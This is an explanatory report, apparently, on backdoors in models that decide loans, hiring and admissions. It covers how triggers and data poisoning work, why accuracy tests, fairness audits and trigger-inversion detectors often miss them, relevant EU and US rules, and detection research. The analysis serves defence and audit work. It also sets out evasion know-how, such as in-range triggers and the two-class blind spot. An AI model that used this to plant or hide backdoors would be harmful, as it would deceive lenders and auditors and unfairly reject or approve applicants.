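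If a backdoor used a dialect as its trigger for rejecting applicants, the rejections could pass for ordinary bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models rated texts in AAVE and in standard English. All 19 rated the AAVE texts as less hireable, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin. The gap in ratings of professional tone was more than twice as large and was significant for every model. The bias may be worse in shortlisting, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that it grows when a model compares texts directly.

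Untampered models also mark down African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so finding this bias in a screening model doesn't show that someone sabotaged it. Only an unusually large effect, compared with that of a similar model from a trusted source, would point to sabotage. The distinction hardly matters to an applicant who writes in AAVE every day, because their writing would always trigger the backdoor, which in practice would amount to a bias that someone introduced deliberately.

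A trigger intended for fraud can also affect people who have no part in it. *FIDA* (2026), a study of backdoors in face recognition, used features such as eyebrows, lip colour, glasses and facial hair as triggers. Some people have those features anyway, and the study did not measure how often they would set off the backdoor by accident. Even if only 1 per cent of 50,000 honest applicants matched an approval trigger, they would cause 500 accidental activations, half as many as the 1,000 the seller arranged in the loan example. If the trigger caused rejections instead, those 500 people would be turned away because of their facial features.

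### Why hidden rejections last longer

A bought approval leaves evidence, because the lender can later compare the model's prediction with whether the borrower repaid. A rejected applicant has no repayment record to compare. Similarly, an employer finds out when a new employee does badly, but rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have done.

Suppose a trigger makes a model reject 1,000 good applicants who each wanted to borrow 10,000 dollars. About 950 of them would have repaid. If each of those would have brought in interest worth 8 per cent of the loan, the lender gives up 760,000 dollars of interest and avoids 300,000 dollars of losses on the other 50, so it is 460,000 dollars worse off. Its accounts don't show this shortfall. The default rate stays at 5 per cent, because the missing loans would have performed like the others. If the lender normally approves 50,000 of 100,000 applications,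 the only visible change is that the approval rate falls from 50 to 49 per cent.

The difference grows when the lender retrains the model on its own results. The attacker in the earlier example planted 1,000 invented loans with the trigger and the label "repaid". Retraining adds the 1,000 bought loans, 400 of which have the label "default", so the default rate among the 2,000 loans with the trigger is 20 per cent. A lender with a 10 per cent threshold would probably stop approving such applicants, which means that data from the fraudulent loans partly corrects the model. Hidden rejections, by contrast, produce no new loans, so the attacker's false records remain almost the only evidence about applicants with the trigger, and the next model will learn the same thing from them.

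Lenders can sometimes find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Credit bureau records may show that an applicant later repaid a different lender, and a bank can approve a small random sample of the people its model rejects. Most employers and universities have no similar checks. Rejected applicants can complain, but each sees only one decision, and most good applicants have been rejected before.

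### Cases on record

The best-documented precedent comes from outside machine learning, in software that Eddie Tipton wrote and several US state lotteries used to draw winning numbers. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), a file on the state's machines replaced the random numbers with predictable ones only when the date was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, the day was a Wednesday or Saturday, and the time was after 8 p.m.

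Those conditions worked as a trigger. Each of the three dates falls on a Wednesday or Saturday in about two years out of seven, so on average the file affected less than one draw a year. Between December 2007 and December 2010 it affected four draws. The numbers in those draws would have looked random to anyone who did not know how Tipton's program produced them, so watching the results would not have exposed the program.

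The lottery had taken a sensible precaution, which was to have outside experts check the software. But the file on the machines was not the one that Tipton's employer had submitted for checking. Someone had installed the code after a security firm's audit, according to iNFOnews' *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told investigators that, by Tipton's account, the altered file had exactly the same size and checksum as the approved one. (A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, which people use to confirm that nobody has changed it.)

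Tipton needed outside partners, as the seller of a loan trigger would. He gave Rhodes index cards with sets of numbers for the 29 December 2007 draw, and one set won a $2 million jackpot, which paid about $783,000 in cash after tax. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and admitted supplying the numbers for wins in four states from 2005 to 2011. The Daily Hampshire Gazette (2017) put the total payout at $2.2 million. The Gazette reported that Tipton was sentenced to up to 25 years.

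No test of the machines uncovered the scheme. Texas investigators came close in 2006, after a tip that Tipton's brother Tommy had $500,000 in cash. Tommy told them he had won a share of a Colorado jackpot, and they did not know that his brother had written the program that drew the numbers. The scheme came to light only because the group tried to collect a $16.5 million jackpot in Iowa anonymously, which the state's rules forbid. Other machines had been erased or destroyed by then, but Wisconsin had kept its three in locked storage. An analyst found the altered file on them, recreated the four draws and got the same numbers.

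That evidence would be harder to obtain from a learned model. Tipton's file contained explicit conditions that an expert could read, whereas a trained network spreads a trigger over many weights. A lender that overwrites its old models would also leave nothing to examine.

There appears to be no documented case of a planted trigger in a learned model that decided real applications. The nearest cases are attempts to manipulate models through their input, such as hidden text in real résumés. Zhang and colleagues also mention researchers who used similar tricks in 2025 to influence the peer review of their papers.

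There may be no known cases because few people have tried, since forging payslips or bribing a loan officer takes less skill. But it may also be that victims seldom notice such a backdoor, or prefer not to publicise it. If each backdoor had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, a figure chosen only for illustration, and 20 were in use, there would be a 36 per cent chance that the public had heard of none. With 60 in use, the chance would be about 5 per cent. On that assumption, the lack of known cases is good evidence against hundreds of such schemes but is compatible with a dozen.

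## What accuracy tests and fairness audits can and cannot find

An accuracy test compares a model's decisions with known outcomes, and a fairness audit compares approval rates between groups. Both are likely to miss a backdoor when auditors test the model on normal applications, those applications rarely contain the trigger, and the auditors report averages, which a few odd decisions hardly change. All three conditions usually hold, but an auditor can often change one of them and then has a fair chance of finding evidence of a backdoor.

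### What a sample misses

Suppose a share $p$ of applications contains the trigger and an auditor picks $n$ applications at random. The chance that none of them contains it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The table gives this chance in per cent.

| Applications with the trigger | 1,000 tested | 5,000 tested | 100,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37 | 0.7 | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 61 | 0.005 |
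| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 95 | 37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 90 |

In the earlier example of common values in a rare combination, 15 loans in 100,000 had all three values. An audit of 5,000 loans would have a 47 per cent chance of including none of them. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the auditor needs about $3/p$ loans, where $p$ is the proportion with all three values, or about 20,000 in this example.

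Even if the test data includes an application that triggers the backdoor, the auditor may not notice the wrong approval. If a model is right 85 per cent of the time, random sampling typically shifts its measured accuracy on 5,000 applications by about half a percentage point, while one wrong approval shifts it by 0.02 points.

Some triggers are common enough to appear in honest applications. Suppose 1 per cent of honest applicants write in the trigger style. A sample of 5,000 then contains about 50 of them, and if the model would have approved half of those anyway, the trigger changes about 25 decisions to approvals. Even if all 25 are wrong, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, which looks like chance variation. Somebody who read those 25 approvals side by side might well notice the style, but the accuracy figure gives nobody a reason to read them.

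The source of the test data also matters. A lender often sets aside part of its historical data for testing before it trains the model. If a data broker has poisoned the whole set, the test portion contains poisoned records too. In the loan example, the attacker added 1,000 invented loans to 100,000 real ones, so a random test portion of 5,000 would contain about 50 invented loans. The backdoored model approves them, and because they are falsely labeled "repaid", all 50 decisions count as correct and slightly raise the model's score.

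### Too many patterns to try

Instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up, a tester could try every pattern it might consist of. Take a model with 60 fields and divide the values of each into ten bands. The number of ways to set $k$ of the fields is

$$\binom{60}{k} \times 10^k$$

This gives 600 for one field, 177,000 for two, about 34 million for three and nearly 5 billion for four.

Trying each three-field combination on 100 rejected applications would mean scoring 3.4 billion altered applications. This would take 13 months through a supplier's online service that answers 100 queries a second, but about an hour for a lender that has the model file and can score a million records a second. Even at the faster rate, testing every six-field combination this way would take almost 160 years.

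Ten bands may also be too coarse. Snoogle's trigger was in the last digits of the loan amount, so a tester who tries one amount from each band will almost certainly miss it. The search also produces false alarms, because even a model without a backdoor will approve most people when they are given a high income, a small loan and a clean repayment history. If one combination in a thousand gets most people approved for legitimate reasons like these, the tester has 34,000 results to explain.

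Testers often change one field at a time and watch the score. Covering all 600 single-field settings this way takes little effort, and it would expose a trigger that is an out-of-range value in one field if the tester included such values. But a model can pass all 600 tests and still have a backdoor triggered by a combination of three common values, because those values have almost no effect until all three are present.

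### Approval rates by group

Fairness audits usually divide one group's approval rate by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

Suppose a model approves 40 per cent of each of two groups, and 0.5 per cent of the applicants in one group then start using an approval trigger. That group's rate rises to 40.3 per cent and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.99. With $a$ for the normal approval rate and $q$ for the share of the favoured group that uses the trigger, the ratio is

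$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,q}$$

The ratio falls to 0.8 only when $q$ reaches about 17 per cent. An auditor who ignored the threshold and tested for any difference would need more than 200,000 applicants in each group to distinguish a gap of 0.3 points from chance.

The formula gives a much smaller trigger share when few people succeed. If an employer's model passes only 2 per cent of applicants, a trigger share of 0.5 per cent is enough to bring the ratio down to 0.8. Chance could still explain the gap, because with 5,000 applicants in each group the model would pass about 100 from one and 125 from the other, and a gap that large arises by chance about one time in ten. Even if the auditor took the gap seriously, they would probably conclude that the model is biased and have no particular reason to suspect a trigger.

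If both groups use an approval trigger equally, the ratio of their approval rates doesn't change, however many people buy approvals. Triggers that cause rejections are no easier to detect. If 0.5 per cent of one group's applications contain one, the ratio is 0.995, and the share has to reach 20 per cent before the ratio falls to 0.8. No ratio can reveal a trigger that is missing from the auditor's copies of the applications, which is why the models that Xue and colleagues poisoned looked fair on ordinary text.

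### Paired applications

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. An auditor can use the same method to look for style and layout triggers. The auditor takes 50 rejected applications, rewrites each in a chosen style, checks that every date and qualification is unchanged, and submits the new versions.

Some decisions will change even without a backdoor. The untampered models that Chen and Xiao tested changed more than a quarter of their comparisons when only the presentation changed. A changed decision alone therefore does not prove that a model has a backdoor, and the auditor has to look at the direction and consistency of the changes. If the model approves 45 of 50 previously rejected applications after they are rewritten, instability is a poor explanation. The auditor can check this by rewriting 50 approved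 applications in the same style. An unstable model will reject some of them, but a model with an approval trigger will still approve nearly all. A model without a backdoor may also approve more applications written in a certain style, so the auditor can also test whether the style affects a comparable model from another source as strongly.

This needs only black-box access, which means being able to submit applications and see the results. For layout triggers, the auditor has to submit actual files through the system that applicants use, because the parser determines what reaches the model. The workload is modest. Rewriting 50 rejected and 50 approved applications in each of the 14 styles that You and colleagues used produces 1,400 applications. Repeating this separately for six demographic groups, in case the trigger works on only one of them, brings the total to 8,400.

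Paired rewriting is limited because nobody can list all the possible styles, but the auditor may not have to guess the trigger style exactly. When Wei and colleagues used a legal style as a trigger, the backdoor also activated on at least 11 per cent of ordinary customer-support tickets, so a similar style might produce enough odd results to justify a closer look. A trigger that combines exact values in a record does not activate on near matches, and paired rewriting would not find it.

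### Suspected triggers

Sometimes an auditor has a particular pattern to test, perhaps because an employee reported it or investigators found it in an application coach's notes. The auditor adds the pattern to applications that the model has rejected and counts the approvals, then runs the same altered applications through a model from another source. This again requires only black-box access. Twenty applications may be enough, because if a model without the backdoor would approve one in ten of the altered applications, the chance of it approving all 20 is one in $10^{20}$.

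The test works for any fixed trigger, such as a style, a layout or a set of values, but it depends entirely on the tip. It fails when the trigger needs a key, as Snoogle's did, because copying one customer's changes into another application may do nothing.

### A second model

A lender can train its own model on data it trusts, run it alongside the supplier's model on every live application and review the cases where the two disagree, all without knowing what the trigger looks like. Suppose that two models without backdoors would disagree on 5 per cent of 100,000 applications, and that another 200 applicants have bought a trigger for the supplier's model. Those 200 are only 0.2 per cent of the applications but almost 4 per cent of the disagreements. Their share should be higher still if the reviewer looks only at cases where the supplier's model approves somebody whom the lender's model rates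 as a very bad risk.

This method requires the lender to have trustworthy data, the skill to train a model and black-box access to the supplier's model. It can reveal every kind of approval trigger discussed so far, including one with a key, because a buyer's application still describes a bad risk. It can also reveal hidden rejections if the lender reviews the strong applicants whom the supplier's model rejected. It cannot reveal a trigger that nobody has used yet.

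It is hard to ensure that the two models are independent. If both learn from the same poisoned records, they learn the same backdoor and give the buyers the same decisions. The same can happen if both start from the same pretrained language model. Similar training data can be a problem even when it is clean, since the inherent triggers that Tao and colleagues found in one image classifier mostly worked on others with similar training data. A lender may wrongly believe that two suppliers are independent when both buy loan histories from the same broker.

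### Approved cases that fail

A lender can also compare the applications for loans that defaulted, especially those that defaulted early, with the applications for loans that were repaid, and look for values or writing habits that are much more common in the first group. This requires the stored applications and repayment records but no access to the model, so an outside investigator could do it even if the supplier refused to cooperate.

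In the earlier example, buyers took out 1,000 of a lender's 50,000 loans, and 400 of those defaulted. The bought loans were 2 per cent of all loans but 14 per cent of the defaults. If they all share one combination of three values, that combination will have 400 defaults instead of the 50 or so expected at an ordinary default rate, which is enough to stand out even among 34 million combinations.

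A small scheme is much harder to find. Suppose only 20 people buy the trigger and eight of them default, when one default would be normal. The chance of eight or more defaults among 20 ordinary loans is about three in a million. But if the analyst checks 34 million combinations and each covers 20 loans, about 100 of them will have that many defaults by chance. The large number of possible triggers therefore makes a real one hard to recognise in the results, as well as making it slow to test a model directly. A tip would help enormously, because eight defaults out of 20 are strong evidence of a trigger if the analyst chose the pattern beforehand.

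The review finds only approval triggers, and only after the money is gone. If the people who bought a trigger have nothing visible in common, as may happen with a keyed trigger, it would show up as unexplained losses. An employer can similarly review new staff who turn out to lack the skills on their résumés, although most employers have far fewer cases to compare.

Programs that estimate how much each field contributed to a decision may help with any of these audits, but someone who controls a model can design it to make those estimates misleading.

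### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists the uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk. The list includes deciding admission to educational institutions, filtering job applications and evaluating people's creditworthiness. (The entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so it doesn't cover the card-fraud models described earlier.)

The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A backdoored loan model first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, and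 its supplier could keep selling copies, provided the design stays the same.

Once the duties apply, high-risk systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent and detect poisoning, meaning manipulation of the training data or of pretrained components, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 15*. A draft European standard is supposed to turn this into practical requirements. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, mostly repeats the Act's list of attacks, so it is hard to tell whether the standard will require any particular test.

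Article 15 seems to be aimed at outside attackers, since it requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase covers a broker who sells poisoned loan records or a stranger who publishes a backdoored language model. It does not obviously cover Snoogle, which built the model itself, or an employee with permission to edit the training data.

Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, providers of admissions, hiring and credit systems (the companies that develop them or have them developed) also assess their own compliance with the Act, with no outside body involved. The Commission can change this, but for now a provider that had planted a backdoor would itself certify that the model met the rules.

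The data rules help more with tracing a backdoor than with finding one. The European Commission's online text of *Article 10* requires providers to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data. Good records of these would help an investigator who already suspected a group of loans. The article also requires test data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. A representative sample is suitable for testing accuracy and fairness, but rare triggers tend to be missing from it.

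Two provisions in the 2026 regulation could help an honest provider. First, outside suppliers of models, tools and components must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. This requirement excludes free and open-source tools and components, except general-purpose AI models, although a backdoor can enter through open-source code. Second, providers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. A search for a group-conditioned trigger would probably need such data.

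A dishonest provider could complete every document without revealing anything, though an honest one that took all this seriously might well find a backdoor planted by somebody else.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since 5 July 2023. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, then divides each rate by that of the most selected category. The rule sets no minimum for this ratio.

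The audit would almost never reveal a trigger. It does not check whether the people selected were qualified, so it cannot detect individual bad decisions. The ratio might fall noticeably at an employer that selects very few applicants if the trigger's users came mostly from one group, but readers of the audit would see only an unexplained difference between groups.

Auditors normally use historical data from real applicants and may use test data only where there is too little history, as Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144* explains. Historical data are more useful for finding backdoors because they contain any triggers that applicants have used, which invented test data would not. An auditor could therefore do more than the law requires and examine the surprising selections one by one.

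### Guidance for US banks

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) comes closest to recommending audits that could find a backdoor. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other bank regulators in April, replacing guidance from 2011. It describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, analysing outliers and, for some models, benchmarking against other models. It also calls for review by independent experts with enough influence to force changes, which would make it harder for an insider to plant a backdoor. Banks that use outside suppliers are still expected to validate the model and monitor its results, even if they do not receive the code or data.

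A bank that thoroughly checked its decisions against a second model and reviewed its failed loans would have a reasonable chance of noticing an approval trigger that many people had used. It would probably miss one that only a few people had used, and it might never find rejections caused by a trigger.

But no bank has to do this, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

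It also excludes generative AI, so it would apply to a small language model that a bank had turned into a classifier, but apparently not to a chatbot-style model that the bank instructs to read and rate applications. Ordinary rule-based software is excluded too, so a secret override in the program around the model, like Tipton's lottery code, would not count as a model risk.

Regulators may ask for more later. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI, in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. By June, regulators were questioning banks about their use of AI but not yet telling them what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

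## Detecting backdoors in record-based models

Someone who has the training records or the model's weights, not just its decisions, can look for the backdoor directly. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers. In *Tabdoor*, Pleiter and colleagues adapted three of them to records, and Tajalli and colleagues tested a larger number against CatBack. Most of the methods did badly, although the design of some of the tests made that result inevitable.

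### Spectral signatures

The trigger settles the decision by itself, so training tends to make a neural network's activations (the numbers in its internal representation of a record) respond to it strongly. Poisoned records then have activations unlike those of honest records with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to clean a training set:

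1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the records with one label, such as "repaid", and collect their activations from a late layer.
3. Subtract the average and find the direction in which the activations vary most.
4. Score each record by how far it lies along that direction.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could plausibly have poisoned.
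6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new model on what is left.

With $h(x_i)$ for the activations of record $i$, $\bar h$ for their average and $v$ for the direction of greatest variation, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((h(x_i) - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the two kinds of record if their average activations, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{poisoned}}$, are far enough apart:

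$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the records with that label, and $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. The proof requires the two groups' averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart if 5 per cent of these records are poisoned, and more than $24\sigma$ apart if 1 per cent are. The method can work with less separation, but a small number of poisoned records is harder to find.

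The cleaning worked very well on images. The trigger had succeeded around 90 per cent of the time with 250 poisoned pictures, about 5 per cent of one class. After the cleaning, models misclassified pictures with the trigger about as rarely as a model trained only on clean data.

Pleiter and colleagues applied the method to TabNet, using the 64 numbers that enter its last layer. The poisoned records were mostly separate from the clean ones, including in the loan data, and they judged this the best of their three defences. The separation was less clear for the in-range trigger on the forest data. On the particle data, records with that trigger overlapped with the clean ones, probably because the trigger's values already pushed unpoisoned models towards the target label.

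However, the researchers knew which records they had poisoned and highlighted them in their charts. A lender would see a single histogram without the highlighting and have to guess where to set the cutoff. In one version of the forest test, a label that nobody had attacked produced much the same histogram as the target label.

CatBack was harder to detect. Tajalli and colleagues gave the detector the number of poisoned records, and it still failed in more than three quarters of cases. It did best on the bank-marketing data. In most other cases, the target label's scores looked like those of any other label, so the method discarded clean records from every class. The original rule would remove clean records even if detection were perfect. The census training data contained 520 poisoned records out of 26,048, so the rule would remove 780 records from each of the two classes, and at least 1,040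 of these 1,560 records would be clean.

The card-fraud data violate the proof's assumption that poisoned records are a minority of their class. Only 0.2 per cent of payments are fraudulent, so an attacker who relabels 2 per cent of all payments as fraud creates about ten false frauds for each real one, and the real frauds become the outliers. But a bank can catch this attack just by counting labels, without using spectral signatures, because its fraud rate will be eleven times what it should be.

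Spectral signatures also require the training records. A dishonest vendor will withhold these or remove the poisoned ones before sharing them, so the method mainly suits a lender that buys data and trains its own model. An attacker who knows which defence the lender uses often does better than these results suggest. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, spectral methods cannot detect one of their backdoors.

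### Looking for unusual records

A lender with the training data could also search it for unusual records without examining the network. Tajalli and colleagues tried two widely used methods. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random fields and flags records that end up alone after only a few splits. DBSCAN groups records that have enough close neighbours and flags those that belong to no group.

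| Data set | Program | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
| Census income | DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |
| Forest types | Isolation Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 |
| Forest types | DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 |

Isolation Forest flagged 520 census records, none of them poisoned, whereas a random selection of 520 would have included about ten poisoned records. This suggests that the poisoned records looked more ordinary than the rest. That fits the attack's design, since CatBack's search for a trigger penalises values far from the most common ones.

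DBSCAN flagged 56 per cent of the clean census records and 18 per cent of the poisoned ones. Its settings were probably wrong, since it flagged more than half of the records as unusual, so this is weak evidence about how well DBSCAN could do with better ones. On the forest data it beat chance, flagging 23 per cent of the poisoned records and 14 per cent of the clean ones, but a reviewer would still have to read about 31 flagged records to find one poisoned record.

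Tabular foundation models, the newest kind of record-based model, read a set of labelled example rows each time they make a decision. Lenders that use them should check these rows as well as the training data. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that worked at least 96 per cent of the time by poisoning 10 of 2,000 such rows.

### Trigger inversion and the problem of two labels

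A lender that has bought a finished model can try *trigger inversion*, a search for the smallest input change that forces the model to output one label. This requires the weights and some correctly labelled records, but not the training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) describes the best-known version, which treats a trigger as a shortcut into the target label.

For each label, one detection program looks for the smallest change that would make the model assign that label to all records with other labels. If the label is an attacker's target, the change should be no larger than the trigger. The program then checks whether any label needs a much smaller change than the others. This assumes that most labels have no backdoor.

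To decide what counts as "much easier", the program measures how far each size is from the median. Write $s_k$ for the size of the change that forces label $k$, and $m$ for the median of all the sizes. The anomaly score is

$$A_k = \frac{|s_k - m|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - m|}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A label is suspicious if it is easier to reach than the median and scores above 2. Suppose a model has five labels, with sizes 55, 60, 64, 70 and 16. The median is 60, the distances from it are 5, 0, 4, 10 and 44, and the median distance is 5. The last label scores $44/(1.4826 \times 5)$, or about 5.9, and is very probably a target.

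With only two labels, the median is halfway between the two sizes, so both are the same distance from it:

$$|s_1 - m| = |s_2 - m| = \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{2}$$

The median of two equal distances is that same distance. It therefore cancels, and both labels score

$$A_1 = A_2 = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.6745$$

An approve-or-reject model can never reach the threshold of 2, however obvious its backdoor. If forcing an approval takes one changed field and forcing a rejection takes forty, the score is 0.67, and it is the same if the numbers are 20 and 21. If the two numbers are equal, the score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

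Tajalli and colleagues ran this test on three neural networks for each of four two-class data sets. Of the 12 backdoored models, 11 scored between 0.66 and 0.68, and all 12 clean models scored between 0.67 and 0.69. The remaining backdoored model scored 0.37, which is impossible under the formula, so their program must have differed from the formula in some detail. A crude backdoor would have scored the same as CatBack, though Tajalli and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of CatBack's stealth. *Tabdoor*, which shares three authors with CatBack, had already noted that the method fails with two classes.

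The forest data have seven classes, enough for the test to work, but it missed the backdoor in both TabNet and SAINT. A backdoored TabNet scored 0.005 and a clean one 1.91, although a backdoor should raise the score. SAINT's score rose with the backdoor, from 0.67 to 1.52, but stayed below the threshold. These few results are the only real evidence that CatBack evades trigger inversion.

The same constant seems to have spoiled CatBack's test of another method, Beatrix. Beatrix (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*) records which neurons tend to be active together when a model processes clean inputs from each class, then flags inputs that produce unusual combinations. It needs the model's weights and a small set of clean data. It was designed for triggers that vary from one input to the next, as CatBack's altered records do. On images with such triggers, its F1 score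 was 91 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned inputs a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

Beatrix checks single inputs and also gives each class an anomaly score. Tajalli and colleagues report only the natural logarithm of the class score. For 11 of the 12 two-class models it was about −0.394, which is the logarithm of 0.6745. Beatrix's last step apparently compares the two classes in the same way as Neural Cleanse. Without results for single inputs, the paper does not show whether Beatrix could have caught individual applications containing the trigger, which is what a lender would most want to know.

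### Triggers that look like important fields

Pleiter and colleagues searched more directly. They set one field at a time to each of its possible values, and to some values slightly out of range, and watched how a model's decisions changed across the test set.

The search produced false leads in important fields. In the forest data, even a clean model predicted the same class every time at high values of elevation. A backdoored model reliably gave the target class at the trigger value of elevation, but at another value it put every record into a class that was not the target. These false leads disappeared when the trigger was in a less important field, the slope of the ground.

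The loan data caused a similar problem. Changing only one field of a two-field trigger did not always fully activate the backdoor, while certain values of the loan's sub-grade made even a clean model put more than 90 per cent of loans in one class. A search for the smallest change would therefore probably report the sub-grade and miss the real trigger.

There may be no general way to separate triggers from legitimate features automatically. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a trigger is indistinguishable from a strong feature that was already in the data, so a search for poisoned examples is a search for strong features. A human reviewer can often tell the difference, since a good repayment history is a sensible reason to approve a loan and a particular combination of loan term and purpose is not. But the reviewer needs a list of features short enough to read.

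*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete to decide exactly whether a common type of network has a trigger in a given set of fields. Such problems are thought to be even harder than NP-complete ones, so a faster computer would help only up to a point, and practical searches have to approximate.

### A test designed for two labels

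Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, test each label without comparing it with the others. In a loan model, their method would start with, say, 20 applications that the model rejects. For each one, a program finds the smallest change that gets it approved, then makes the same change to the other 19 and counts how many the model now approves.

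Without a backdoor, one applicant might need a slightly higher income to be approved and another a smaller loan, so a change that works for one rarely works for the others. With a backdoor, the program should keep finding the trigger, which works for every applicant. The *expected transferability* is the average share of other applications that a change flips. If it is above one half, the method reports a backdoor that forces approvals. The tester repeats the procedure with approved applications to look for a backdoor that forces rejections.

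The threshold of one half comes from considering applications in pairs. Let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each application's change also flips the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the probability that neither change does. In the remaining pairs only one of the two changes transfers, so those pairs contribute half their probability to the average:

$$\text{ET} = P_{\text{both}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}\big)$$

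The result is above one half exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. Unlike the score in Neural Cleanse, it doesn't depend on the number of labels.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two-class image problems, with 20 clean images per class. It fully identified the attack in 239 of 250 backdoored classifiers. They used two search programs, one for faint patterns added to the whole image and one for patches that replace part of it. The first wrongly flagged none of the 145 clean classifiers, and the second wrongly flagged 14. If these rates carried over to loan models, a lender could expect a false alarm on about one clean model in ten, because it would not know which kind of trigger to look for and would have to run both programs.

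The expected-transferability test may not carry over to record-based models. If a scorecard with no backdoor adds up points, and the smallest change that gets an applicant approved always pushes in the same direction and varies only in size, then a change that works for someone 30 points short also works for someone 10 points short, but not the other way round. Exactly one change transfers in every such pair, so the probabilities that both transfer and that neither transfers are zero, and the expected transferability is exactly one half. Applicants who are equally short count as mutual transfers and push the result above the threshold. Loan records contain many round numbers and categories, which makes such ties likely, so the test could wrongly flag the scorecard as backdoored.

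Neural networks for records are more flexible than a scorecard, but a few dominant fields could have a similar effect. The clean image classifiers had a much wider margin for error. In the three for which Xiang and colleagues give exact figures, the highest value was 0.27, while the backdoored classifiers ranged from 0.65 to 0.99. A lender could measure the normal value for loan models by training a clean one, although the method was meant to make that unnecessary.

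### Which fields drive a decision

One recent detector was designed with records in mind. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, studied a network that classifies internet traffic as harmless or malicious from 121 fields. Each neuron in it either switches off or passes its input on, so for any single record the network reduces to a weighted sum. The contribution of field $j$ to the decision on record $i$ is

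$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the field's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is its weight in that sum. The method calculates these contributions for every record that the model calls harmless and groups records with similar contributions. An analyst then looks for fields whose average contribution differs most between groups.

The researchers poisoned 1 per cent of the data by setting one field, the maximum "time to live" of a data packet, to 66, and labelled the malicious records among them harmless. The method produced two groups. All 3,233 records in the smaller group had the value 66, compared with three in the larger group. With a trigger made of two fields, the smaller group again contained only records with the trigger, but another 430 records with the trigger ended up in the larger group.

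They then removed the backdoor by deleting the connections that the trigger fields used, without retraining the model. The model had recognised 5 per cent of malicious traffic that carried the one-field trigger. After the repair it recognised 91 per cent, about the same as for malicious traffic without the trigger. For the two-field trigger, the rate rose from 0 to 90 per cent.

These triggers were easy to detect. Legitimate traffic in the data had values from 62 to 64, so a range check would have found the trigger value of 66 immediately. A trigger within the normal range would be a much better test, and the signal already weakened when the trigger used two fields instead of one. Høyheim and colleagues also acknowledge that they used a single synthetic data set, planted the backdoors themselves, and cannot distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary field that the model relies on too heavily.

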